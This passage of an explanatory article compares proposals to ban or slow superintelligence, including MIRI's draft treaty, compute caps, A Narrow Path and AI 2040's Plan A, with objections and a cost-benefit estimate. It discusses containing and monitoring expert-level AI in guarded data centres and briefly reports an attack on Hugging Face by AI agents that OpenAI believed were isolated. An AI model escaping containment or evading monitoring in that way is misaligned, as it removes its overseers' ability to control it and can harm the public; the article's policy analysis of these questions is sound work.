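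The drafters rely on persuasion because they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. They describe six stages that governments could go through. The first two include joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and limits start only in the third. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. But a channel can last for decades, as the Cold War hotline did, and a government can keep using it without ever accepting limits.

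### Rival proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is much shorter than the draft treaty and has attracted far more support. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its tens of thousands of signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Such different people could agree partly because the statement leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to violators.

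*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a later post by one signatory on the blog Continuations, proposes a simpler limit, a cap on the gigawatts of new data centres that the United States and China build. Satellites could check much of this without either country having to let inspectors inside. But the cap would not cover existing chips, and companies could replace them with more efficient ones. The writer hoped that Trump and Xi would make a deal at their September summit, but they agreed only to more talks.

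Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, was an early advocate of banning superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which he wrote with Akash Wasil, borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. His later plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, so regulating the companies building it isn't enough. The plan also targets steps towards superintelligence, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems.

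*How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in Miotti's plan with those in the MIRI draft and in proposals by Anthony Aguirre and by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column of the table below applies the earlier formula to these limits.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 28 hours |
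| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | 12 days |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3 years |

A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because only a large site could exceed it quickly, and it would disrupt the industry less. But it would leave less room for error. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

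In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed slowing AI development instead of stopping it. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but one that the project recommends. In its central plan, Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a limit on ability that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who works on the project, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

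Alexander argues against waiting longer because arms control agreements tend to collapse and falling computing requirements would eventually let almost anyone build dangerous AI. The project also calculates that a secret effort using the undiscovered 1.5% of chips would take a little over a decade to become a decisive threat. Until then, the monitored companies would stay well ahead of it, which they could not do under MIRI's treaty. That treaty would ban research so that the wait could last decades if necessary. Alexander thinks that fully stopping progress in algorithms and chips could require measures that look authoritarian.

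The two groups mainly disagree about whether people can safely use AI as capable as the best human experts. Plan A would keep such systems in guarded data centres with slow outside connections, where people and other AI systems would monitor everything they did. MIRI's drafters doubt that early systems this capable could be controlled, or that any safe enough to use could solve the problem quickly. The attack on Hugging Face supports their caution, because OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents responsible. Plan A's security would be much tighter than a company test's, but it would have to contain much more capable systems.

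### The case against a ban

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared regulating AI out of fear of superintelligence to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers made jets safe by building them and fixing what went wrong, and LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way. He also thinks today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

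The drafters reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so people have to stop before one exists. Investigators can learn from an air crash, but the drafters fear that the first AI accident would leave nobody alive to investigate. That is a good answer if the danger is real and near. If LeCun is right about language models, however, a ban on large training runs would impose a heavy burden and prevent little harm. The danger would come from some new method, and officials enforcing the research ban would have to recognise it before anyone knew what it looked like.

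Opponents also worry about who would hold power under a ban. Two governments would decide which AI methods the rest of the world could use, inspect developers' training data and question scientists about their work. Either could use these powers against critics or commercial rivals. The drafters answer that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. But that comparison assumes somebody could control a superintelligence, which the drafters think unlikely. They propose narrow powers and public reporting, which would help only if both governments respected them.

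The third major objection is that a ban would deprive people of medical cures and economic growth. The drafters accept this, though companies could still run existing models and get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Supporters of Plan A say it would avoid most of the loss. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that world output could double every year even during a slowdown. When advocates of faster AI criticised the plan, he told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." His figure comes from the project's own scenario and depends on vast numbers of AI systems as capable as top experts. MIRI's treaty would forbid those systems, so its supporters can't promise the same benefits.

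How long a halt is worth depends heavily on the risk it removes. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything. Suppose the true risk is 10% and a halt would remove all of it. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected 820 million deaths avoided. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence would end all death the day it arrived, a halt would save more lives than it cost for up to

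820 ÷ 60 ≈ 14 years

That assumption is as favorable to superintelligence as possible, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. A higher risk or smaller benefits would justify a longer halt, and MIRI's drafters think the risk is higher. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects the full benefits would accept a delay of little more than a year.
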